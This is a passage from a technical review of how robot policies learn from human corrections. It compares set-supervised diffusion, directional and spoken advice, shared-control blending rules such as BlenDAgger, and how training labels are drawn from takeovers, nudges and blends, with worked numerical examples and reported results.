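CLIC's training needs the probability that the policy gives to each candidate action, which a diffusion policy doesn't supply. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the policy generate its own training targets. For each step of an action chunk, the acceptable set is a ball around the human's action, and the ball is larger the further the policy's action was from the human's. The policy refines random noise into a chunk as usual, but after each round of refinement the algorithm replaces any action outside its ball with the human's action. The training target is the finished chunk, which is a plan that the policy might have produced and that is consistent with the correction.

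This successor method keeps the sets but can't use directional advice, the kind of feedback for which they were most needed. The operator has to take over and keep control for at least a full chunk. The method assumes that each of the human's actions is better than the policy's action at the same step, whatever happened earlier in the chunk. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that directional corrections might break this assumption.

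With takeovers, the new method helps mainly when corrections are sloppy. Across four simulated tasks, its average success rate was 91.8%, compared with 87.8% for an ordinary diffusion policy. With random noise added to the corrections, the figures were 86.5% and 71.1%. CLIC averaged only 77.2% without the noise. In the earlier paper, where the robots took velocity commands instead of positions, its best version scored 97.4% on takeover data, so the rankings among these methods evidently depend on the setup.

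The team also trained a real arm to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. On the hardest starting arrangements, policies trained on 50 demonstrations alone never succeeded. When 40 episodes with corrections were added to the training data, the new method succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and the ordinary diffusion policy in 23. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the operator had been correcting the new method's mistakes, which may have given it an advantage. Generating the targets took about 38% of the total training time.

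### Directions that teach an objective

The methods described so far use advice to change the robot's action, but *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses it to learn what the person wants the robot to achieve. The robot plans each motion by minimising a weighted sum of features such as joint angle and motor effort. The designer picks the features, and the robot learns the weights from the advice.

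With two weights, every possible combination is a point on a flat map. The robot picks a point as its guess, plans the best motion for those weights and starts moving. While it is moving, the operator advises "left". The algorithm uses equations for how the robot moves to work out which weights would have made a small push to the left lower the cost. Those weights all lie on one side of a straight line, and the algorithm discards everything on the other side. The line passes through the robot's guess because the motion was already the best one for that guess, so no small push could improve it. With three weights the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

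It is easy to conclude that each correction halves the possibilities, but the method doesn't guarantee that. What is always half is the range of valid advice: any direction less than 90° away from the steepest improvement will do. How much a correction removes depends on where the cut falls. The algorithm therefore places each guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, so that no cut can shave off only a sliver. With n weights, every correction then removes at least 1/n of the volume, and after k corrections at most

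(1 − 1/n)^k

of the original volume is left. The guaranteed cut is a half only when there are two weights. In a simulated pendulum task with four weights, the guarantee required up to 55 corrections to reach the chosen precision. If every correction had removed exactly half, 23 would have been enough.

Advice used in this way stays valid whatever the robot does later, because each cut is based on the weights the person has in mind. But if one wrong correction removes the true weights, no later correction can bring them back. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut. The method also needs an accurate model of the robot's motion and a list of features that captures what the person cares about. It converges in tens of corrections largely because it has only a few numbers to learn, while a network that works from camera images has millions.

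Leaving out the size can be an advantage, because a correction with a definite size can easily overshoot and make the motion worse when it is already close to the desired one. In the pendulum simulation, Jin and colleagues compared their method with one that uses the size of each correction. With the largest size they tried, the other method's motion approached the desired one, then moved sharply away after about 30 corrections. They also report that, in a study with two games, people succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections with directional advice.

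### Spoken corrections

People often give directions in words, which a large language model can turn into training data. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), Liu, Chen and colleagues had the operator stop the robot and explain what it should have done. Their system, OLAF, gave the explanation to GPT-4, which chose the best match from a list of candidate actions. OLAF then relabelled the recording from just before the stop with the chosen actions and retrained the policy on it. The words left out the size of the correction, so the candidate actions supplied it, much as e does in COACH.

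Later systems made language part of the policy. In *RT-H* (2024), the network first predicts a short phrase such as "move arm left", then predicts the action from the phrase and the camera image. An operator can replace the phrase, and the network sets the distance using what it has learned about similar scenes. This improves on a preset distance because "left" can mean a few millimetres near a slot and several centimetres in open space. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), one network gives spoken-style instructions to another that moves the arms. The operator's remarks override those instructions, and the first network later learns from the remarks.

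In both designs, words mainly select among motions the robot can already make. If the robot always stops 4 mm short when told to "move left", repeating the phrase may get the card to the slot this time, but new phrases alone won't teach it to move more precisely.

### Little skill, many signals

Directional advice requires very little effort from the operator at each moment. Choosing among three options for each dimension of a six-dimensional action conveys less than ten bits of information. The operator needs no leader arm or practice at steering one. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of feedback is less mentally demanding than demonstrating. The total effort may still be high, though, if the operator has to give many more signals.

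The CLIC simulations give the clearest measure of how much learning slows when advice leaves out the size of a correction. The same version of CLIC learned the same four tasks from complete expert actions and from directions alone. Average success was nearly equal, at 95.4% with complete actions and 93.3% with directions. But with directions, the learner needed about 43,400 steps to get close to its final performance, 39% more than the 31,200 it needed with complete actions. The scripted teacher could give advice on every second step, so it may have given as many as 21,700 directions in that time. It also gave exact directions in every dimension at once, which a person with a keyboard can't do, so the slowdown is likely to be larger with human advice.

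This favours using directions late in training, when the policy is nearly right. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues did this when teaching a real arm to pour marbles from a bottle into a small bowl. For roughly the first 16 episodes the operator took full control, because that was easier when the policy had learned little. After that, the operator gave only directions. The success rate rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. The team didn't test continued takeovers, so it is unclear whether directions were better for the second stage or just more convenient.

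Directions are least useful when the robot needs rescuing. In a takeover, the operator can demonstrate a recovery for the policy to copy, but in COACH and CLIC the policy stays in control, so the robot recovers only if the advice changes the policy quickly enough. In the 2018 tests on a real wheeled robot, the episode ended when the robot left the track. If a robot arm knocked a part out of reach, a person would have to reset the scene, and the data would contain no example of how to get the part back.

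## Blending the operator's command with the policy's

The policy's share, α, largely determines how well a blend (1 − α)h + αp works. Researchers first studied how to set α to help people control robots, and only some of what they learned applies to training robots.

### An idea from assistive robotics

The standard formulation comes from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). It addresses teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot through an interface such as a joystick. The interface limits the person's control, since a two-axis joystick can't command every joint of an arm at once. The robot therefore predicts what the person is trying to do, computes its own command for doing it, and blends the two commands. Choosing how much weight to give each command is called arbitration.

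Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, credit Dragan and Srinivasa with showing that several older kinds of assistance are blends with a particular rule for α. These include full takeover by the robot and the virtual fixture, which holds a surgical tool to a set path whatever the surgeon's hand does. From a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that α should depend on the context, including how confident the robot is in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

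Assistance succeeds if the person gets the cup, even if the robot would do no better alone the next day, but training succeeds only if the policy works better once the person has gone. So a blending rule that operators find comfortable could still produce poor training data.

### What can set the weight

Many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. In one simple version, which Javdani and colleagues used as a baseline, confidence depends on the distance d to the nearest target:

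confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

D is the distance beyond which the robot has no confidence at all. If D is 20 cm, confidence is 0.25 when the gripper is 15 cm from a cup and 0.75 when it is 5 cm away. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), on controlling an arm through a brain-computer interface, uses an S-shaped curve instead, and guarantees the user a minimum share that the designers adapt to the individual. (There α stands for the user's share. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses it for the robot's share, as here.)

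A blending system that waits to help until it is confident of the operator's goal often helps late. Javdani and colleagues tested a robot that helped people pick up a bite of food with a fork. With several bites on the plate, the blending system took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. This is less of a problem when an operator corrects a trained policy, because the policy is already doing a task and doesn't have to infer the operator's goal.

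Other rules depend on the surroundings or on the two commands. *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, 2017) sets α to e^(−C × clearance) for a simulated wheelchair. C is a constant, and clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the planned path, scaled to between 0 and 1. The planner's share therefore rises towards 1 as the wheelchair approaches a wall. One of Zhou and colleagues' rules raises α when the two commands point the same way.

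A fixed weight is simpler, but a value that works in one scene may fail in another. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) simulated a robot that followed a recorded path around an obstacle, then moved the obstacle into the path. A simulated operator pushed away from the obstacle whenever the robot got too close. The highest weight α that avoided a collision was 0.1 for one obstacle position and 0.6 for another, so a weight tuned for the second position would have caused collisions in the first.

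The weight can also be learned. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to combine the two commands. The robot had a separate plan for each object it might grasp. The reward favoured following the robot when all the plans pointed roughly the same way, and following the person when they diverged, as they do in front of an obstacle or between two objects. Oh and colleagues report that this worked better than direct control, but they trained and tested it with simulated people.

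### When two good plans make a bad average

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the slot. The policy plans to pass 10 cm to the left of it, and the operator steers to pass 10 cm to the right. Both plans are safe, but an equal blend sends the gripper straight at the bottle. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, makes this objection and argues that changing α doesn't solve the problem, because a high α overrides a good choice by the operator and a low one leaves the operator without help.

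A collision isn't inevitable in practice. The operator can see the gripper heading for the bottle and push harder, and the policy may switch sides at its next query. But by then their commands have been cancelling each other out for some time, and the gripper is closer to the bottle.

Trautman's alternative keeps all the policy's plans until the operator's command is known. Say the policy gives a 60% probability to passing 10 cm to the left and 40% to passing 9 cm to the right, while the operator steers 10 cm to the right. The method multiplies each plan's probability by a score for how well it agrees with the operator:

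e^(−(distance between the two)² / 2s)

Here s sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. With s at 50 cm², the left-hand plan is 20 cm from the operator's and scores 0.6 × 0.018, or about 0.011. The right-hand plan is 1 cm away and scores 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40. This is about 36 times higher, so the robot passes between 9 and 10 cm to the right of the bottle.

Trautman also proved that ordinary blending is a special case of this method. If the policy has only one plan, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it, the best compromise is exactly a weighted average, and the policy's share grows as its uncertainty shrinks. Averaging therefore makes sense when there is one good way to do a task but becomes unreliable when there are several.

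Trautman ran no experiments, but Ezeh and colleagues later tested the idea. Ten people drove the simulated wheelchair along a tight corridor and through a narrow doorway, using interfaces designed for people who can't use a joystick. The table gives the average number of collisions:

| Interface | No assistance | Ordinary blending | Probabilistic method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
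| Head-operated switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods prevented most collisions, and Ezeh and colleagues judged their overall performance to be similar. This may be because their version of blending was unlikely to average the user's and planner's commands into a bad one. It gave the planner nearly full control close to obstacles, and the planner always aimed for a point 1 m away in the direction the user had indicated, so the two commands rarely pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. But a second experiment, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found the probabilistic method safer, particularly for novices.

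### Letting the operator's command shape the robot's

Another reply to the objection is to stop treating the commands as two separate signals. In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) distinguish policy blending, which combines the commands in parallel, from policy shaping, which puts them in series, so that the robot takes the person's command into account before choosing its own. They note that policy shaping takes more computation, and that people have reported feeling less comfortable with it even when it performs better.

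In Javdani and colleagues' method, the robot estimates how likely the person is to want each object and chooses the motion that brings it closer to all of them on average. If a canteen, a block and a cup are all ahead, moving forward helps no matter which one the person wants, so the robot can start helping immediately.

Ten people used this method and ordinary blending to grasp the three objects. They were faster and used the joystick less with the new method, but they felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though that difference could be chance. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". The people who preferred blending had often pushed against the robot's assistance.

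Generative models offer another way to put the commands in series. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the user's action, then has a diffusion model trained on good behaviour remove it. As more noise is added, the result moves away from what the user did and towards the training data, until at the maximum nothing of the user's intention is left. The amount of noise therefore acts like α, but the result is an action that is plausible under the model rather than a weighted average of two actions.

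*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies Trautman's kind of reasoning to a large vision-language-action model without retraining it. It steers the model while the model generates a plan, because it can't list every plan the model might produce. The model uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into an action chunk step by step. At each step, the software estimates the finished chunk and pushes the numbers towards the joystick command. The push starts strong and fades to zero by the end, and its overall strength depends on a setting for how far to trust the joystick.

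People using this system to put a grape in a drawer took significantly shorter paths than with ordinary blending or direct joystick control. They also finished faster than with the joystick alone, but Song and colleagues report no significant time saving over ordinary blending. The steering gave much smoother motion than an adaptation of Yoneda and colleagues' method, with typical acceleration about a quarter as high. The adaptation suited this model badly because the model generates 32 numbers per step and the robot uses only eight of them. The joystick command could supply starting values for those eight, but the other 24 had to start as pure noise.

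Song and colleagues' approach assumes that the operator wants something the policy might have done anyway, so it is poorly suited to training a policy that always aims 4 mm to the left. Choosing a policy's starting numbers has the same limit for training. An ordinary blend can at least produce motions that the policy never would.

### How BlenDAgger computes its weight

BlenDAgger, from Smith and colleagues, uses ordinary blending to collect training data. While the operator corrects the robot, the robot executes a blend of the operator's command and the policy's, and the policy later trains on the blended commands. In one simulated test, this worked better than training on the operator's commands alone.

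Operators rarely control all six directions of motion at once, so the system computes separate values of α, one for horizontal motion, one for vertical motion and one for rotation. In the card-and-slot example, an equal blend halved both the operator's sideways motion and the policy's descent. With separate weights, the operator can mostly control the sideways motion while the policy controls the descent.

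Three quantities determine each weight:

- S, the similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Vertical motion has only two directions, so there S can only be 1 or −1.
- C, the policy's confidence, depends on how familiar the scene is. The system converts the current observation into a list of numbers, using the policy's own image encoder, and finds the 10th most similar observation in the training data. The further away that one is, the lower the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.
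- M, the magnitude, is how hard the operator is pushing, from 0 to 1.

An S-shaped function converts the first two into factors between 0 and 1:

f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

The target weight is f(S) × f(C). To avoid sudden changes, the system sets α at each step to the average of this target and the previous α.

Suppose that in the horizontal group the policy commands 0.4 to the right and 0.3 forward, as fractions of full speed, and the operator gently commands 0.2 to the right. The cosine S is then 0.8, and M is 0.2. If C is 0.9, the factors are:

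- f(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73
- f(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88

Their product is 0.64. If the policy had full control before the correction, α falls from 1 to 0.82 at the first step, then to 0.73 and 0.69 as it approaches the target.

If the operator pushes at 0.8 instead, the policy's target share drops to about 0.0001, which is effectively a takeover. A push at half of full speed limits that share to a quarter, even with perfect agreement and confidence. Direction matters just as much. With the gentle push, f(S) falls below one half once the commands are more than about 45° apart, and it is practically zero at right angles.

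BlenDAgger therefore blends only when the operator and the policy roughly agree, and otherwise hands control to the operator within a few steps. This largely avoids the problem with the bottle, because the system would soon stop averaging a command to go left with one to go right.

### Results against HG-DAgger

Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger on two real tasks and three simulated ones. In the first real task, the robot had to pick up a scoop, put more than five almonds in a bag without spilling any, and put the scoop back. In the second, it had to open a cupboard, put a can inside and close the door. For each real task, they trained a diffusion policy on 45 demonstrations, then collected five rounds of 15 correction episodes with each method. The simulated tasks used 50 demonstrations and five rounds of 10 episodes.

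| Task | Trials per policy | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoop almonds (real) | 20 | 15% | 50% |
| Stow a can in a cupboard (real) | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| Prepare coffee (simulated) | 100 | 19% | 27% |
| Thaw food in a microwave (simulated) | 100 | 5% | 12% |
| Pick and place (simulated) | 100 | About 90% | About 90% |

The gaps on the real tasks are large, but 20 trials per round is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as wide as the one for almonds would occur in about one in 25 comparisons, and one as wide as the cupboard gap in about one in nine. BlenDAgger also led in every round on both tasks, which makes luck in the final trials a less likely explanation, but the five results aren't independent because each round reused the data from earlier rounds.

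The gaps in simulation are smaller, and the final differences on the coffee and microwave tasks could both be due to chance. On pick and place, BlenDAgger reached 85% success with a third fewer correction episodes than HG-DAgger, but the two methods ended up level. The coffee task gives the strongest simulated evidence, because the team trained each policy there three times with different random seeds. After three rounds, BlenDAgger averaged 27% success and HG-DAgger 5%. HG-DAgger made up much of the difference in the last two rounds, so blending may mainly have made learning faster on this task.

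A bigger concern is that the operators were two of the paper's authors, who collected all the data behind these results and knew which method they were using. Smith and colleagues argue that the operators' behaviour can't explain the gap, because the number of correction steps and the total size of the input did not differ reliably between the methods. But equally long and forceful corrections can still differ in quality. An operator who expects one method to work better could steer more carefully with it without noticing.

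### Smoother and more familiar motion

The team also looked for reasons blended data might be better. The command changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of corrections with BlenDAgger than with HG-DAgger. Much of this reduction follows from the formula, because a blend makes only a fraction, 1 − α, of the change that a takeover would. The experts' average α during corrections was 0.50, which would halve the change.

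Smith and colleagues attribute the extra smoothness to blending rather than to the gradual change in α, since HG-DAgger used the same smoothing. This holds for the start of a correction, but they don't describe smoothing HG-DAgger at the end of one, so the gradual change in α may explain part of the difference there.

The robot's paths during blended corrections were also 14% closer to paths already in the training data. Xu and colleagues and the *Hand-in-the-Loop* team gave similar explanations for the advantage of nudges, that the data stay close to what the policy already does, and this measurement supports them. However, the evidence only just passed the study's statistical threshold, and with the experts there was no clear difference in how often the robot reached very unfamiliar situations.

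### Does the exact rule matter?

The team removed parts of the rule one at a time and repeated three rounds of the coffee task to find out which parts were necessary. They also measured responsiveness, the median time from the start of a correction until the robot's motion was within 20% of the direction and speed the operator commanded.

| Rule for the weight | Success after three rounds | Time to follow the operator |
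| --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger (takeover) | 5% | 0.15 s |
| Full BlenDAgger rule | 27% | 0.20 s |
| Without confidence | 16% | 0.28 s |
| Without similarity | 22% | 0.20 s |
| Without magnitude | 17% | 0.20 s |
| Confidence only | 23% | 0.33 s |
| Similarity only | 18% | 0.85 s |
| Magnitude only | 11% | 1.02 s |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 15% | 1.15 s |

Every blending rule did better than takeover, even a fixed α of 0.5. Smith and colleagues conclude that blending produces most of the benefit, whatever the exact rule. The ranking of the rules is less reliable, because each simplified rule apparently had only one trained policy per round.

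The rule matters more for responsiveness. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the operator waited 1.15 seconds for the robot to follow, nearly six times as long as with the full rule. That is a long delay when a gripper is about to hit something. A fixed weight never gives the operator more control, so the robot's motion can match the operator's command only when the policy's command is close to it or when the operator exaggerates the command to compensate. Zhou and colleagues' equal blend had trouble for the same basic reason in a task that required steady motion against the policy.

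### Fourteen people with little experience

Smith and colleagues also recruited 15 people and excluded one who turned out to be an expert. Most of the remaining 14 had hardly ever controlled a robot arm. Each person worked on one of the two real tasks. After practising, they completed five trials with each method on each of two policies, the base policy and one that had already had a round of training on expert corrections.

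The team reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there isn't. They counted values above 3 as evidence of a difference, values below about 0.33 as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive.

| Measure | Bayes factor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for successful episodes | 13.3 | Shorter with BlenDAgger |
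| Number of correction steps | 20.5 | Fewer with BlenDAgger |
| Success while collecting data | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Perceived workload | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

The workload score came from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The result was inconclusive, and with only 14 people in a single session, blending could still be easier than takeover. The smoothness result is more surprising, because the commands did change less abruptly but people apparently didn't notice. The smoother transitions may therefore benefit the training data more than the operator's experience.

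The team also trained policies on the novices' corrections. BlenDAgger data improved the policy in all four conditions (two tasks, each with two starting policies) and did better than HG-DAgger data in three of them. On the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger data reduced success to zero in both conditions. Blending may protect the policy from bad corrections, because the policy's own command averaged 57% of the blend while novices were correcting it.

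The protection was only partial, since policies trained on the novices' data improved less than those trained on the experts'. Skill is the likely reason, but the groups also used different equipment on the real robot. The experts used a virtual-reality controller, while the novices used a SpaceMouse, which the team chose because it can be easier to learn.

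## What the learner can attribute to the human

BlenDAgger trains the next policy on blended commands, although on average about half of each blend comes from the old policy. Any algorithm that learns from corrections has to determine how much of the recorded motion to attribute to the operator. That amount depends on the correction mode, what the operator could see and feel, and what the system logged.

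### One error, three inputs

Suppose the gripper is directly above the slot and should not move sideways, but the policy commands 4 mm to the right at every step. Counting rightward movement as positive, the policy's command p is +4 mm and the correct action is 0.

In a takeover, the operator commands 0. In a nudge, the operator adds −4. In an equal blend, the operator also has to command −4, because the robot averages that command with the policy's +4.

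All three corrections change the policy's action by −4. The blend is equivalent to a nudge of (1 − α)(h − p), which is 0.5 × (−4 − 4). The takeover changes the action by h − p, which is 0 − 4.

| Mode | Operator's input | Executed action | Change to the policy's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Nudge | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal blend | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The right label is the executed action, 0, if the learner retrains the policy itself, and the change, −4, if it trains a residual policy on top of the frozen base policy. The operator's input is a less reliable label. It equals the executed action in the takeover and the change in the nudge, but in the blend it equals the change only because α is 0.5. If α were 0.8, the operator would have to command −16 to stop the same drift, while the change would still be −4. A policy that copied the −4 as an action would move 4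 mm to the left, an error as large as the original.

Operators watch the gripper and adjust their input until it stops drifting, without working out these numbers, so they approve the motion they see. What else they can perceive depends on the mode. During a takeover, the robot no longer shows what the policy would do. With Xu and colleagues' handle, the operator feels a force that grows with the change. In a blend, the robot seems to respond too weakly, and the operator has to learn by trial and error how much to exaggerate the input.

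### An operator who doesn't push hard enough

The executed action is the correct label only if the operator got the motion they wanted. An operator who has just started a correction, or who doesn't know that the robot averages the two commands, may command 0 in the equal blend. The robot then moves 2 mm to the right anyway, so the correct label is the operator's command rather than the executed action.

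Many people probably compensate only partly. If the operator commands −2, the robot moves 1 mm to the right. Neither the command nor the executed action is the correct label, but the executed action is closer. In this example, the executed action becomes the better label once the operator makes a third of the necessary compensation, a command of about −1.3.

A blend that only partly corrects the error can still improve the policy. If the operator always commands 0 and each new policy copies the blend perfectly, the error halves with every round, from +4 to +2, then +1, then +0.5. Training on the operator's command would remove the error in one round. A takeover doesn't require choosing between the two, because the robot executes the operator's command, apart from the controller's limits on speed and force.

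### Working backwards from the log

If a system stored the executed action a but not the operator's command, rearranging the blending formula recovers it:

h = p + (a − p) / (1 − α)

In the example, this gives 4 + (−4 / 0.5) = −4. The division magnifies any error in a. An error of 0.1 mm in a becomes an error in h of 0.2 mm when α is 0.5, 1 mm when α is 0.9, and 10 mm when α is 0.99. When α is exactly 1, the robot follows the policy whatever the operator commands, so the log contains no information about h.

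This matters most at the start of a correction, because BlenDAgger's α begins at 1 and falls over several steps. In the gentle push described earlier, α was still 0.82 after the first step, which magnifies errors more than fivefold. Singh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both treat the start of a correction as especially informative, but in a blended correction, that is when h is hardest to recover.

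The formula also needs p and α for the same step. A developer can recompute a missing p by running the old policy on the stored observation, but only if the policy always gives the same output for that observation. A diffusion policy may produce a different plan on a second run unless the system saved the random numbers the first run started from, as Welte and colleagues' system does. And if the controller reduced the command to stay within a speed limit, the formula returns a gentler command than the operator gave. Logging a, p, h and α directly is simpler.

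### Labels that go out of date

Suppose the developers retrain the policy, and its command in the same situation improves from +4 to +1. The stored action, 0, is still right, but adding the stored change, −4, now gives 1 − 4 = −3, an error three times the size of the new policy's own. The −4 from the blend is outdated too, because −1 would now be enough to stop the drift.

The remedy is to keep the observation and the executed action, and to subtract the new policy's command from that action before each round of training. Here that gives 0 − 1 = −1, the change the new policy needs.

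Freezing the base policy also prevents the problem, but a related mistake can occur when operators nudge a robot that already has a residual policy. Suppose the base policy outputs +4 and the first round of training taught the residual policy to output −3, so the robot moves at +1. If the operator then nudges it by −1, the residual policy's new target is its old output plus the nudge, or −4. Training it on −1 alone would bring back most of the original error, leaving the robot at +3.

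Stored directional advice has the same weakness. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues represent each correction, whether complete or directional, as a pair of the robot's action at the time and the action the feedback implies. Unlike a target alone, a stored pair includes the action being corrected.

When the base policy doesn't change, both kinds of label can work. Jiang and colleagues trained one policy to copy the executed actions from a set of takeovers, and a residual policy to predict the difference between the executed and proposed actions in the same recordings. Over four tasks and three amounts of starting data, the policy that copied the actions averaged 44% success and the residual policy 51%. With 300 trials each, that gap could be chance, so it doesn't show that either label is better.

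### Training on the command or on the result

Smith and colleagues compared two training labels for blended corrections on the simulated coffee task. The robot still executed the blended actions, but one policy learned from the human's commands and the other from the blend.

| Training label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human's own command | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Executed blend | 8% | 15% | 27% |

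The executed blend did better in every round, as expected from the example above if operators compensate. But the gap in the last round is only 4 points, and the executed-blend result varied by about that much across three training runs. The figures for the human's commands appear to come from a single run per round. The two options may also have been trained on different data after the first round, because each round's policy helps collect the next round's corrections.

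BlenDAgger's rule for α may have kept the two labels close together. In the running example, the operator and the policy push in opposite directions, so the rule would set α's target to almost zero. Because the system moves α halfway to its target at each step, α would fall from 1 to about 0.06 in four steps. After that, the operator would be steering almost directly, and the executed action would nearly match the command.

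An equal blend would be a stronger test of which label to use, because the operator has to exaggerate throughout the correction. Smith and colleagues trained policies on data collected with a fixed α of 0.5, but they report no policy trained on the operators' commands. The test therefore gives modest support for using executed actions as labels, and it provides little evidence about systems with a fixed weight.

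### What an operator's silence means

In most correction episodes, the operator does nothing for much of the time. HG-DAgger discards the frames recorded while the operator isn't intervening. A learner that copies them treats every uncorrected action as right, which gave erratic results in Ai and colleagues' experiments.

In simulation, Smith and colleagues added the stretches in which the policy ran alone to the training data. On the real robot, this made the policy worse, probably because it drove worse there without help, so they used the original demonstrations instead.

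Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed a weaker reading of silence, in which an operator who doesn't step in considers the policy's action "good enough", though perhaps not what they would have done. In the running example, an operator who tolerates a drift of 1 mm never corrects a policy at +1. Copying those frames would teach the policy that +1 is right, whereas under the weaker reading +1 and 0 are both acceptable.

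Expert Intervention Learning trains a function Q that scores every action in every situation, with lower scores being better. The policy picks the action with the lowest score. The method sorts each recording into three groups, which can overlap, and penalises Q when its scores are inconsistent with those groups. A threshold, B, separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones, and the researchers set it to 0.

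- For the policy's actions well before a takeover, the cost should be at most B. The penalty is max(0, Q − B).
- For its actions just before the takeover, the cost should be above B. The penalty is max(0, B − Q).
- For the operator's actions, the cost should be lower than that of any alternative. The penalty adds up every amount by which Q rates the operator's action as more expensive than another.

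If Q assigns a cost of −0.5 to an action from just before the takeover, the penalty is 0.5, and training raises that cost. The same cost for an early, uncorrected action brings no penalty. Dropping the first two rules leaves HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues proved that a policy trained only on the third rule can learn to recover perfectly from trouble and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. They also showed that the first two rules alone can be enough, so in principle a robot could learn only from someone pressing an emergency stop.

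Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark. The researchers marked the last 15, about 3 metres of driving, because the car planned that far ahead.

On a tight right turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps of driving, 223 of them by the human, while Expert Intervention Learning took 1,120 steps, 311 of them by the human. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than the other method's. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from sharp recoveries, while Expert Intervention Learning had also learned that the smooth stretches between them were acceptable. The test involved one human expert and apparently one training run per method.

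The absence of intervention is informative only if the operator has a steady standard for when to intervene. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a scripted expert intervened. An expert that intervened too early had to do more of the driving and kept the car from making instructive mistakes, while one that intervened too late gave the policy too little feedback to learn from.

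Other methods use the timing of takeovers in different ways. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on the observation that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of the task, and to hand back control once it is through. The method therefore gives takeover frames extra weight in training. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) modeled when people intervene, so a policy can learn from the steps without intervention as well as from the corrections.

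*Q-OIL* (2026) supports part of this account. It recorded eight experienced operators supervising a simulated robot on three tasks as the robot learned. The operators tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, but their corrective actions scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases on a reference measure of how promising an action was for the task. Every operator's interventions were also less efficient than their demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task.

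The start of a takeover may therefore show that something is wrong more reliably than the operator's next action shows how to fix it. For this reason, *Q-OIL* uses corrections only as soft guidance. A learner can also use task reward to judge which corrections helped.

### What the policy would have done

A takeover can also show what the operator rejected, if the policy keeps making predictions in the background. PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a preference method from Jiang and colleagues, treats the prediction shown in the headset as rejected while the operator holds the trigger. When the operator releases it, PHIL treats the latest prediction as accepted and excludes it from the rejected examples.

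Each rejected prediction covers 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. PHIL pairs it with the 30 actions the robot executed from the same moment. A 3-second takeover includes about six predictions and yields about five pairs, because the last prediction is accepted. A takeover with only one prediction yields no pairs.

The executed half of a pair can include policy actions as well as human ones. If a pair starts when the operator takes over and the operator lets go after one second, its executed half contains 20 human actions followed by 10 from the policy.

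Training uses the error measure that the policy already has for imitation. Let E₊ be the policy's error in reproducing the executed actions and E₋ its error in reproducing the rejected prediction. For each pair, the preference loss is

−log σ(β(E₋ − E₊))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is 0.69 when the policy reproduces both equally well, and it approaches zero as the executed actions become the easier of the two to reproduce. PHIL adds this to the ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations.

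The running example shows why the demonstrations are needed. Suppose the policy outputs a single number x and the error is the squared distance. The rejected action is +4 and the executed one is 0, so

E₋ − E₊ = (x − 4)² − x² = 16 − 8x

At x = 0 the difference is 16, and at x = −2 it is 32. The loss therefore keeps falling after the policy has passed the right action, because moving left also takes it further from the rejected one. The gradient shrinks as σ flattens out, and the demonstrations limit how far the policy moves, but nothing in the pair itself stops the policy at the right action. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues make the related criticism that comparing two actions leaves most other actions unconstrained. Their sets of acceptable actions are meant to fix this.

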